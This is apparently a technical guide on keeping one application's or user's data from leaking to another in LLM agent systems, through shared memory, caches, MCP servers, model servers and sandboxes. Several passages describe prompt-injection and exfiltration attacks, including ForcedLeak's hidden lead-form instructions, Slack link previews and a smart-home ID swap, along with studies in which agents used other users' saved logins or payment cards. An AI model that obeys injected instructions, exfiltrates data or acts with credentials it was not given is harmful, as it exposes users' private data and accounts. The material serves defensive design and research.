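Administrators can also grant a role too broadly. Microsoft lets them assign roles on the whole Foundry resource or on a single project, and its suggested starting roles for developers and project identities apply to the whole resource. A help-desk developer with such a role could also reach payroll's project. Under the instructions for standard setup, administrators assign the developers' role on the project instead, which is safer for payroll.

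These limits apply when a person or program signs in with its own identity. But an account key is a shared secret for a whole account, so anyone who has it gets the access it carries, whatever their role. The key alone doesn't show which application used it. A help-desk application limited to its own project could still read payroll's files if its settings contained a key to the storage account that both use. By default, Foundry keeps the keys for its connections to other services in a managed vault, which makes them harder to steal but doesn't reduce the access they give.

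Microsoft says it will retire the service's older version, Agents (classic), on 31 March 2027, so companies moving to the new version should recheck their role assignments.

### Contamination without an attacker

An agent can also apply one caller's conventions to another's request without revealing a secret. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. In one example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. Another user, who means the calendar year, later asks the same question and gets a wrong answer based on the first user's definition.

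The researchers tested two kinds of shared state with agents running on GPT-4o. One agent answered questions about two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and kept a memory of earlier questions and the code that solved them. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where every user's conversation stayed in one shared history. The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who introduced them, such as rounding costs or leaving certain messages out of a count. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without the convention, and ran each pair three times.

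The table shows how often the earlier conversation changed the later result. The last column gives the rate when a language model removed personal conventions from each exchange before the agent saved it.

| Test | Contaminated runs | Contaminated runs after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 57.4% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well for Slack because the convention existed only as text. In the hospital tests, the cleaner removed the sentence about rounding but left the rounding command in the saved code, which the agent then copied. Conventions that affected a whole procedure, such as the order of steps, were hardest to remove because no single line contained them.

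In eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so a user would have had no obvious reason to doubt them. The rates are a poor guide to how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that could cause errors and matched them with related tasks. But the results show that a shared memory can cause failures even when everyone is honest and no data is secret.

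The same thing could happen between the company's applications. If payroll tells the agent to leave contractors out of its employee count, the agent may later leave them out when the help desk orders laptops, and the help desk will order too few. Giving each application its own memory would prevent this. Within one application, Yang and colleagues suggest labelling saved material with the user, task and scope it came from, checking it again before using it for someone else, and writing new code instead of copying old solutions.

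### When memory contains someone else's password

A saved credential can do more damage than a saved habit. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can open and change. They distinguish exposure, when another user's credential enters the model's input, from misuse, when the agent acts with it, and harm, when the other user's account changes. In their setting the rate of harm is

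Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(misuse | exposure) × Pr(harm | misuse)

The researchers put 763 past logins into one store. In their main test, the search returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that a task needed. This exposure rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across the 54 ways they tried of writing and searching the notes. Only partitioning the store by user removed the exposure.

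However, the agents rarely acted on what they found. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash never used another user's login in 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and did so in 3 of 60 runs when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

The researchers then made the mistake much more likely by replacing the user's own login for one app with another user's working login and presenting it as the user's record. Each of the seven models tested used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. DeepSeek was exposed to the login in all 35 runs, misused it in 31, and changed the account in 10 of those, so its harm rate was 10/35, or about 29%. When the researchers put the user's own login back beside the other one, DeepSeek's misuse fell from 31 runs to 1.

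The wording of the memory made a large difference to how often the models used the other person's login. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each of four models did so.

| How the memory presents the login | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-6 Sol | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the user's record, with no owner | 31 | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| As the user's record, with the owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 10 | 28 |
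| With the tag and a warning that some sessions were for other people | 1 | 16 | 0 | 23 |
| As a note about an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| As a note about an earlier session "for" a named owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Across all the paired runs, naming the owner in the note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 to 1. But when memory held only the user's own logins, naming the owner led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks. Adding a rule to use a login only if it belonged to the user helped much less, reducing Sonnet's misuse only from 31 runs to 25.

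The owner's name in a note is only text that the model reads, so a wrong name can mislead it. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the owner's name came first in the record, both did so in at least 30 runs. The software therefore has to take the owner's name from the signed-in session when it saves the note. Working out the owner later is unreliable. A language model with a list of users identified the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, but it identified none of the owners whose username was a phone number.

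Filtering by those guessed owners stopped the misuse but left the agent with no notes for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. The software searched everyone's notes first and then discarded the wrong ones, as in the example of Ana's payslip.

The stress test doesn't measure how often real agents misuse accounts, because the researchers built it to provoke the mistake, used mostly template notes and ran it in one simulated environment. So and colleagues recommend naming owners in addition to partitioning the store by user. The company can also keep passwords out of long-term memory entirely, so that the wording of a note can't lead the model to use the wrong one.

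### Why tests that clear memory miss these failures

An old credential can affect a new task through the agent's memory. In the formal account that *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives, the agent's model *f* chooses its next action *a*ₜ from three inputs:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, Trₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

Here *p* is the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of actions and results so far, and *M*ₜ is the agent's memory. A new session starts with a new request and an empty record, but the memory carries over. Suppose an agent saves an administrator's credentials on Monday and finds them in its memory during someone else's task on Friday. The administrator may have logged out by then, but the outside service will accept the credentials until they expire or somebody revokes them.

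A token can also keep working after the consent behind it ends, and an agent can use a permission given for one job on another, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of what agents keep between sessions. The survey found almost no research on retiring tokens once their authority ends, or on tracing which credential allowed which action. A company can do part of this itself by deleting an application's saved tokens when its access ends.

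Testers often clear an agent's memory before each task so that one result doesn't affect the next. This makes results easier to compare, but it also removes any data from earlier sessions that could leak, so an agent that saves every administrator's password would still pass. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that leading agents with low attack rates in single interactions were still vulnerable when hostile text stayed in the conversation, memory or saved skills until a later request. Saved skills, the procedures an agent reuses, were the most vulnerable overall.

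Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *GateMem* that most memory benchmarks also assume a single user, although shared assistants in hospitals and workplaces let several people write to the same memory. With a single user, every record belongs to that user, so a missing filter has no effect.

Checking only whether the agent finished its task can also hide the failure. In the AppWorld study, 29 runs passed the official check even though the agent had used someone else's account. In one run, DeepSeek used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for, and it passed all nine tests.

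A better test for the company would keep memory between sessions and use both applications. An engineer could save a made-up salary that appears nowhere else in a payroll session, then start a help-desk session and ask about it directly, indirectly and by record identifier. She should inspect the search results and the model's input as well as the final reply, because the salary can reach the model without appearing in the reply.

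The test should also include changes in access. Lin and colleagues suggest running the same history in three versions, in which a person keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses and later regains it. They also suggest deleting a record and then restoring an older backup. The restored system should apply the current deletions and permissions, or the backup will bring back data the company has already removed.

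## How shared connections, caches and servers leak data

A salary can reach the help desk even if every stored record has the right owner and every query has the right filter, because data can leak after the payroll database checks permissions. The query result passes through software that serves many callers at once, and that software may send it to the wrong caller or save a copy that another caller later receives. The model server and the machine that runs the agent's code may also keep traces of it.

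### Replies sent to the wrong client

GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the advisory for the flaw CVE-2026-25536, explains how a Model Context Protocol server built with the protocol's official TypeScript software kit could send one client's data to another.

The kit uses a transport object to carry messages between the server and a client, such as an agent's harness. Every request has a number, and the transport records which connection each number came from. When a tool finishes, the transport looks up the number and sends the result to that connection. The kit's clients count their requests from 0, so two clients often use the same number. This is harmless if each client has its own transport, but some developers used one transport for all clients.

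Suppose a payroll session and a help-desk session share a transport:

| Step | What happens | Connection recorded for request 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payroll asks for the salary in record 4471, as its request 5 | Payroll's |
| 2 | The help desk asks for a laptop's warranty date, as its own request 5 | The help desk's |
| 3 | The salary query finishes, and the transport looks up request 5 | The help desk's |
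| 4 | The transport sends the salary to the help desk | The help desk's |

The help desk's harness is waiting for an answer to request 5, so nothing obvious would make it reject this response. The leak requires no attack and can happen even when both sessions hold narrowly scoped tokens.

The kit had a related fault in its server object, which holds the tools. If a developer connected one server object to several transports, each new connection overwrote the server's reference to the previous one. Progress reports and requests for a user's input could then go to the wrong client. During a tool call, these messages leaked silently only if the request numbers matched; otherwise they caused an error. Notices the server sent outside any request always went to the client that had connected last.

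| What the developer reuses | What can reach the wrong client |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a new server object and transport for each request or session | Nothing |
| The server object | Progress reports, notices and requests for input |
| Both objects, without sessions | Every kind of response |

GitHub's advisory is inconsistent about whether final results are safe when only the server object is shared. It first describes them as correctly routed, then explains that the result of a request arriving on an older connection can be sent to a newer one. The safe course is to share neither object.

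The flaw affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists its severity as 7.1 (high). Since version 1.26.0, a server object raises an error if someone tries to connect it twice, and a transport without sessions raises one on its second request. The new version doesn't create the separate objects for the developer, so a server that relied on reuse will stop working properly, instead of leaking data, until someone corrects it.

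Other packages can bring in the old version of the kit, so the company has to check indirect dependencies as well. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) reports that mcp-handler, for example, accepted vulnerable versions until its own version 1.1.0. The company should also test the server with two clients at once, because the fault appears only when there is a second client to receive the data.

### What is known about the Asana incident

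A mix-up between callers is more serious when they belong to different organisations. Asana, whose customers share one project management service, launched a Model Context Protocol server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could use their Asana data from AI applications. On 4 June the company found a bug that could have exposed one customer's data to other customers' users.

Asana told customers on 16 June that the exposure came from a bug in its own code and not from a hack, according to a notice quoted by the security firm UpGuard (2025). The exposure covered projects, teams, tasks and other objects, limited by the user's permissions. Asana reported no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another organisation's data. But it asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently could not rule this out.

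The server was offline from 5 to 17 June. Asana's status notices, as copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the outage only as maintenance until 16 June, when they first mentioned a bug. Asana told BleepingComputer that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand.

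Asana has confirmed only that the cause was "a bug in our code". Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, found no details of the bug in the company's incident report, and a spokesperson did not answer her questions about it.

Two explanations come from security vendors, and neither offers confirmation from Asana. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* states as fact that the server returned cached responses without rechecking which tenant was asking. Levy's *Asana's MCP Bug Wasn't Unique*, which relies on UpGuard's account, says the bug sounded like a confused deputy. Both explanations fit the symptoms, but so would a database query without a tenant filter or a mix-up between connections. The incident shows that a tenant boundary failed for about a month at an established company, but not which mechanism other companies should fix first.

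### A server that anyone could query

UpGuard later found a simpler failure, a public Model Context Protocol server that did not check who was calling it. *Shared Context* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the server was connected to a private equity firm's account at Snowflake, a cloud database service. Anyone on the internet could use it to read 8,385 tables, which included payroll, employees' email, deal details and credentials for many of the firm's other services.

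UpGuard found the server on Friday 20 March 2026 and notified the firm. The data was still accessible on Monday, so UpGuard emailed two employees at their personal addresses, and the firm secured the data that day. The firm never replied to UpGuard or announced the exposure.

The problem was missing authentication, not a mix-up between tenants. Without a caller's identity, the server couldn't check whether the caller owned the data. Snowflake's access controls didn't help, because the server connected with valid access of its own. Pollock points out that even a database with a private network address is exposed if a public server can query it.

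Requiring a sign-in would have kept strangers out, but with one broad credential for everybody, any employee could still have read the payroll tables.

One case is weak evidence of how common such leaks are. Pollock notes that earlier studies had found more than a thousand public servers that let anonymous users list their tools. Listing a tool doesn't prove that a stranger can use it to read anything sensitive, so UpGuard tested what this server would return.

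### Results saved for the next caller

Whatever happened at Asana, a result cache can certainly leak in the way that Adversa AI describes. Such a cache saves the answer to a tool call and returns it when the same call comes again, which avoids repeating a slow query. It finds the answer by means of a key, and the simplest key contains only the call:

*k* = (tool, arguments)

Suppose both of the company's applications use a tool called get_employee. It returns a name, a device and a salary to payroll, but leaves out the salary for the help desk. Payroll looks up record 4471, and the cache saves the full answer. The help desk later makes the same call, which its policy permits. The cache key matches, so the cache returns payroll's answer, including the salary. The record in the database still has the right owner, but the second request never reaches the database.

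The remedy is to put the caller in the key:

*k* = (tenant, application, user, tool, arguments)

The help desk's call now has a different cache key from payroll's, so it finds no saved answer and goes to the database, which leaves out the salary. If two employees use the help desk, neither can receive an answer that the cache saved for the other.

As with an owner filter, the harness has to take the first three values from the signed-in session. The software should also keep the values as separate fields, because simply joining them into one string gives application "ab" with user "c" the same key as application "a" with user "bc".

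A cache lookup with the correct key can still return an answer that the caller is no longer allowed to see. If the payroll clerk moves to another department at noon, her morning results are still in the cache under her name. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this problem of remembering the result of an earlier check. The gate should check her current permissions before every lookup, and the company can delete her entries when her role changes.

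Including the user in the cache key makes the cache less useful, because two people who ask the same question each have to wait for the database. The company can safely leave the user out of the key for information that every caller may read, such as a manufacturer's warranty terms.

### How response time reveals another caller's text

The server that runs the language model also has a cache, which can leak data without returning anyone's text. Before the model writes its first word, the server processes the whole input. For each token (a word or part of one), it computes numbers that the model uses to process later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two inputs that start with the same text need the same computation up to the first difference. A server with prefix caching saves the numbers to avoid computing them twice.

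If an input has *n* tokens and the first *m* match a saved prefix, the time to the first word of the answer is roughly

*T* = *t*₀ + *c*(*n* − *m*)

where *t*₀ is a fixed delay and *c* is the time per token. A caller who receives an unusually quick answer can conclude that the server has recently processed the same opening text. By sending a guess and timing the answer, he can test whether somebody else sent it.

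Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, measured how caching affects response times in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computers. For each of four models, they timed 50 requests with cached opening text and 50 without. Across the models, the average time to the first word ranged from 20 to 318 milliseconds with the cache and from 786 to 2,998 milliseconds without it. The gap exceeded 700 milliseconds for every model, and the two groups of measurements never overlapped.

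The separation was also complete when the requests travelled over the internet, with an average round trip of 78.4 milliseconds. When random delays were added to simulate less regular networks, the separation stayed complete until the delays had a standard deviation above 100 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds, a cached request was still faster than an uncached one between 85% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the model.

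The simulation's figures for individual models look mislabelled. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Phi-4 withstood the added delays best, but Gemma should have, because it has by far the largest gap in their timing table. The general pattern doesn't depend on which model is which, but it may depend on the server, because a faster one would leave a smaller gap to detect and a busy one would add its own delays.

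The attack can only confirm a guess, and the guess must match the prompt from the first token. At the company, a ticket's text comes after the help desk's system prompt, so the ticket's author could not match a payroll request, which begins with a different system prompt. But all help desk tickets follow the same system prompt, so an employee who knows the standard text around a ticket could test a short list of guesses about a colleague's ticket. The risk is greatest from callers who can send requests straight to the model server, because they control the whole input. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating it will be fast whether or not it was right.

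### Saved conversations restored by another caller

Ibrahim and colleagues also found a much more direct leak in llama.cpp's server program, llama-server. When an operator turns on an option for saving conversations, the server can write a conversation's computed state to disk and load it later, so it doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation.

The server required a valid API key, a credential that identifies a client, to save or load anything. But it returned whichever conversation matched the identifier in the request, without checking whether the same client had saved it.

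To test this, the researchers set up two clients with different valid keys. The first started and saved a conversation containing a random secret, and the second asked the server to load that conversation. The server did so in all 200 trials, 50 with each model. The researchers then had the model continue the restored conversation and searched its output for the secret.

| Model | Another client's state restored | Secret reproduced |
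|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| All | 200 of 200 | 126 of 200 |

The 63% in the last column measures how often these models repeated the secret under one procedure. The second client obtained the state every time, so the server didn't protect the other 37% of conversations either. A different request might have led Phi-4 to repeat the secret more often.

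The result covers one version of llama-server with conversation saving turned on. The study also tested Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models locally, but for other leaks. The study provides no evidence that hosted services such as OpenAI's have the same flaw. The researchers controlled both clients, so the trials don't measure how easily a stranger would find the right identifier. An internet search on 4 July 2026 listed 1,221 publicly reachable llama.cpp servers, but that count doesn't show how many had saving turned on.

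To fix this, the server should record who saved each state and refuse to load it for anyone else, just as a store of conversation threads should. Turning off the save option also closes this route, but it doesn't stop the timing leak, which doesn't depend on saved conversations.

### What separate prefix caches cost

The same kind of key that separates saved results can also prevent the timing leak. If the key for each saved prefix includes the tenant, application and user, an employee's guess can match only text from her own requests, so the answer comes no faster when a colleague has sent the same text.

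The price is that the server has to process common text again for each caller. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure separate caches, but their times with and without the cache give an idea of the cost. For Qwen, a request took 47 milliseconds with the cache and 1,150 without. Suppose 200 employees send requests that begin with the same long text, and the server never has to discard anything. The average waits would be:

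| Requests from each employee | One cache for everyone | One cache per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 seconds | 1.15 seconds |
| 10 | 0.05 seconds | 0.16 seconds |

An employee notices the delay mainly on her first request. Separate caches also use more memory, because the server stores up to 200 copies of the same computation. In practice, the server would have to discard some entries early, which would slow down more requests than the table shows.

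Much of the repeated text contains no user data. The help desk's system prompt and tool descriptions are the same for every employee, and they come first in the input. The server can share the saved computation for that part among all help-desk users and use a private key for everything after it. An attacker who tests the shared part learns only that somebody has used the help desk. The harness has to mark where the shared part ends, and the text before that mark should not include a customer's name or a password.

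If the company uses a hosted model, the provider controls the cache. A provider that keeps its customers' caches separate may still treat payroll and the help desk as one customer if both use the same account. The company should find out whether the provider separates caches by account, project or user before it relies on that separation.

### Containers and virtual machines

Agents also run code. The help desk's agent might write a script to read a log file that a stranger attached to a ticket, while payroll's agent writes one to add up salaries. If both scripts run on the same machine under the same account, the help desk's script can read any file that payroll's script leaves behind.

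Giving each session its own container normally prevents this, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel can let hostile code escape its container and enter the others. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. The hypervisor offers a program far fewer operations than a full kernel does, so it usually gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw.

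| | One container per session | One small virtual machine per session |
|---|---|---|
| Files and processes | Separate | Separate |
| Kernel | Shared | Separate |
| Start-up time and memory | Lower | Higher |
| Processor and other hardware | Usually shared | Usually shared |
| Folders that the company attaches to both sessions | Shared | Shared |
| Tool servers, result caches and model server | Shared | Shared |

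The extra barrier of a virtual machine is probably worth the overhead for scripts that handle strangers' files next to payroll data. The company also has to discard each machine when the session ends, because a virtual machine that serves payroll in the morning and the help desk in the afternoon can carry files between them as easily as an ordinary computer can. The company can start clean machines in advance so that callers don't have to wait.

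Neither arrangement hides how busy the hardware is, so one session can still signal to another by varying its load, as Lampson described in 1973. They also don't correct mistakes in the services the sessions call. Two virtual machines connected to a tool server with one shared transport can still receive each other's results. If both hold the same broad credential, each can read the other application's data directly.

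The model server is the hardest of these services to divide because loading a large model takes time and memory, and operators usually keep one copy running for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues sent prompts from 12 callers, one after another, through a single llama.cpp process and then searched its memory. They found 110 copies of text from 11 of the 12 callers. With a modified version that cleared some of the memory after use, they found 78 copies, still from 11 callers. In a separate test, they found no prompts in the memory regions they examined after the process had ended.

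A client on the network can't search the server's memory this way. The study assumes that the attacker's program runs on the same computer under the same user account. An agent's scripts would be such a program if they ran there, so the company should keep them off the machine that serves the model. Payroll's prompts would still share a process with the help desk's. If that risk is unacceptable, the company can run a separate model server for payroll, which means paying for hardware to hold another copy of the model.

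## How limits follow data after it has been read

Separate caches, servers and machines keep payroll's data from reaching the help desk by accident, but they don't stop an agent from reading a record it is allowed to read and then putting the contents in a message it is allowed to send. For example, the help-desk agent might be allowed to read the absence calendar to arrange laptop deliveries, and to reply to whoever filed a ticket. Ben files a ticket asking when his colleague Ana can collect her laptop, and the agent replies that she is on sick leave until the 14th. The policy permits both the read and the reply, but Ben has no right to know about Ana's sick leave.

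If *E* is the set of effective permissions, the gate checked that

(read, *x*) ∈ *E* and (send, *v*) ∈ *E*

for the calendar entry *x* and the recipient *v*. The disclosure is legitimate only if a further condition holds, *v* ∈ readers(*x*), where readers(*x*) is the set of people who may know what *x* contains. To check this condition when the agent sends the reply, the software has to remember what the agent read earlier. A policy that examines each call separately has no such record.

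### A leak through an approved address

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform, shows how an attacker can use this gap. Companies use Agentforce to build agents that work with their customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security firm Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves web form enquiries as sales leads.

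*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker submits a lead form containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks the agent about that lead, the agent follows the hidden instructions along with the employee's request and sends customer data to an address the attacker controls. The access check allows the agent to read this data because the employee is allowed to see it.

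Salesforce had a list of approved web addresses, so Kolhe's description of the destination as unchecked isn't quite right. But one address on the list had an expired registration, so anyone could buy it for $5. Kolhe writes that attackers did buy it, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes it only as something attackers could have exploited. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had regained control of the address and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses.

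An accurate list would have stopped this attack. But a list of addresses applies equally to all data, so it can't let the agent send a partner an order number but not the customer's phone number.

Kolhe groups ForcedLeak with three other flaws disclosed in 2025. In one, an agent posted a link in Slack with stolen data in its address. Slack fetched the link to preview it, which sent the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking. A check on who can read the channel would have missed this, because the real recipient was the server named in the link. Another flaw, in a ServiceNow product, let an attacker impersonate a user. Checking recipients would not have helped there, because the attacker appeared to be someone with access, so Kolhe's claim that the four flaws share one pattern is too broad.

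### A ceiling that can only come down

One remedy is to take away the agent's ways of sending data before it reads anything sensitive. The network company Cloudflare published a design for this in August 2026. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, treats each task as a separate run with its own permissions, and has software outside the model check every action against the task and what the agent has already read. The design has six parts:

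| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Identity broker | Issues a credential that expires with the task and works only with a key the harness holds |
| Access engine | Sets the ceiling when the task starts and checks each request against it |
| Mediation layer | Enforces the decisions on tool calls and on network connections |
| Trust Ratchet | Removes permissions when the agent reads protected data |
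| Activity log | Records each action, who it was for and whether it read or changed data |
| Grant review loop | Uses the log to propose changes to the permissions of future tasks |

The ceiling comes from a template that somebody approves once for each kind of task. When a task starts, the access engine intersects the template with the permissions of whoever started the task and of the agent's service. It then applies the policies of the data's owner and the tenant. If *C*₀ is the ceiling and *C*ₜ is the set of actions still available after *t* changes of state, then

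*C*₀ = template ∩ *P*(initiator) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(owner) ∩ *P*(tenant)

*C*ₜ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ₜ

No one can restore a permission during the task, not even a person who approves requests. An agent that needs more permissions must start a new task, which is authorized separately. Under the Model Context Protocol, by contrast, requests for missing scopes can add permissions during a task.

The Trust Ratchet makes the set shrink. The policy lists in advance which reads count as protected and which permissions each of them removes. When the agent makes a protected read, the change happens in this order:

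1. The harness receives the data but withholds it from the model.
2. A central store records the task's new, narrower state.
3. Every enforcement point stops using the old state, clears its saved decisions and confirms the change. The harness cancels or finishes work already under way, and the network closes or rechecks open connections.
4. The harness gives the data to the model once all the confirmations have arrived. If one is missing, the model never receives the data.

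The order matters because an agent may have several calls or sub-agents running at once. If the model received the data first, a sub-agent with an open connection could send it out before the network closed that connection.

### The ledger example

Silverlock illustrates the design with an agent that checks a finance team's accounts every night. It compares a report from a payment processor with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the team's channel. It can also contact the processor's support desk about certain exceptions.

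1. **Start.** A scheduler starts the task. The access engine sets a ten-minute ceiling that covers the processor's report, the two ledgers, the support desk and one fixed form of message to the finance channel. The agent has no general tool for sending messages or opening web connections.
2. **First protected read.** The agent requests the report. The policy classifies it as protected, so the harness withholds it while the ratchet removes access to both the processor and its support desk. Only the two ledgers and the finance message remain. The harness then releases the report to the model.
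3. **Reading the ledgers.** The agent reads both ledgers, and the log records the reads.
4. **Attack.** A memo in one ledger contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so. The harness refuses, because the ratchet has removed the support desk, and the network separately refuses a direct connection to the same destination.
5. **Output.** Trusted software checks the result, which may contain only a status and totals, and stores it under an identifier. The agent passes that identifier to the posting tool, which sends the stored result to the finance channel. With no field for free text, the agent has nowhere to put an account history.

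Checking each call on its own would have allowed the support request, because the ceiling included the support desk when the task began.

A drawback in this example is that the agent loses access to the support desk before it has read any of the report. It could still tell the processor that the report was missing, but not that a payment in the report didn't match the ledger, which is presumably the exception the finance team cares about most. Reporting a mismatch would take a new task. Under Silverlock's rules, protected data can enter a new task only with restrictions at least as strict as before, unless someone with the authority to do so lowers its classification. A person or a fixed rule would therefore have to decide that the processor may see, for example, a transaction number and an amount. This seems like the right place for such a decision, but a routine query now needs a second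 task and a release rule.

Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet policy will also block harmless actions. The log can show which ones, and the review loop can propose a wider template, which applies only to later tasks and only if a policy owner approves it. Repeated refusals are weak evidence that a permission is needed, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

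The design is a reference architecture, which specifies what each part must guarantee but not the details of how to build it. Silverlock reports no measurements of attacks stopped, tasks lost or time added. Cloudflare sells the kind of network services the design relies on. Silverlock also lists ways data could still leak, such as through a compromised destination that the policy approves, an output format that is too loose, or a connection that bypasses the enforcement points. Misclassifying protected data would also defeat the design, because the ratchet moves only when the software recognises the data as protected.

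### Labels that travel with data

After one protected read, the ratchet restricts the whole task, including messages unrelated to the protected data. A finer method, called information-flow control, labels each piece of data and carries the labels over to anything derived from it. It usually uses a secrecy label, which limits who may receive the data, and an integrity label, which limits what the data may influence.

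Suppose an output is made from items *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. The labels combine as follows:

- readers(output) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)
- The output is trusted only if every item is trusted.

For example, the payroll agent reads a salary record and an email in which a stranger, claiming to be the employee, asks for payment to a new account:

| Item | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Salary record 4471 | Payroll | Trusted |
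| Email about a new bank account | Payroll and help desk | Untrusted |
| Summary of both | Payroll | Untrusted |

The summary has both restrictions, although neither source has both. The gate blocks the agent from sending the summary to the help desk, because it may contain the salary. The gate also blocks the agent from using it to change the employee's bank details, because a stranger's text may have determined the account number.

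Software can work out which sources an ordinary program's output depends on by following each value from one variable to the next, but it can't do this inside a language model, where any word in the context may influence any word of the answer. Asking the model which sources it used would be no safer than asking it to follow a rule. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes carries the combined labels of everything in its context.

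Under that assumption, restrictions accumulate quickly. Once the payroll agent has read one salary record and one outside email, it can neither write to anyone outside payroll nor take a sensitive action. To get any work done, the company needs rules for releasing narrow results, such as a yes-or-no answer on whether this month's payments balanced, and ways to keep data out of the agent's context.

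### SEAgent: rules about paths

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a framework that uses mandatory access control. Under this kind of control, the system applies fixed rules to every program instead of letting the data's owner decide who gets access. SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases rather than individual items. For example, a tool that reads email might have the labels "personal" and "high sensitivity".

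As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has flowed between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks the email tool if the agent has already read from a sensitive personal source. Another blocks sensitive actions after the agent has read unverified material from outside. Like the ratchet, these rules apply whatever the email contains, so the agent can't email even a weather report after opening a bank statement.

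Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's protection on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and its usefulness on a different collection, API-Bank. The table gives their overall result on AgentDojo and the share of correct tool calls on API-Bank with SEAgent's memory component switched on.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% |
| Correct calls, one-tool tasks | 75.82% | 77.78% |
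| Correct calls, two-tool tasks | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Correct calls, tasks with three or more tools | 66.67% | 77.78% |
| Correct calls, average | 72.97% | 68.29% |

Ji and colleagues call the average difference modest, but the drop of 24 points on two-tool tasks is not, and tasks with more than one tool are the ones where information flows matter. The difference is reversed for tasks with three or more tools, so some of the drop may be chance. In a version of the test without the memory component, correctness on two-tool tasks fell by only 8 points, and SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks in the whole set. The memory component, in which a language model selects what to carry over from earlier turns, may therefore account for more of the loss than the rules do.

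Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's protection and usefulness on different tasks, and their main results don't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks it completed. This matters because an agent that refused every call would also let 0% of attacks succeed. SEAgent's 0% result also depends on correct labels, which a language model drafted and people checked.

SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, contrary to the principle of refusing by default. The email rule applies to only one tool, so it wouldn't stop the same data from leaving in a ticket comment. When a rule requires the user's approval, the user can also make a permanent exception for that path.

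### CaMeL and FIDES: keeping untrusted text from the planner

SEAgent lets the model read untrusted text and then restricts what the model does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which keeps that text away from the model that makes the plan. A privileged model sees only the user's request and decides which tools to call and in what order. A separate, quarantined model reads emails and documents and extracts values from them, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

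Hostile text therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change a value that a step uses. Ji and colleagues showed this with a smart-home agent. The owner asks it to grant door access to his daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that replaces her ID with his own. CaMeL follows the correct plan, reads the message and grants access to the attacker.

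A policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would block both the attack and the owner's real request, which depends on an ID in an untrusted message. Labels can identify this problem, but someone still has to confirm the ID or look it up in a trusted list.

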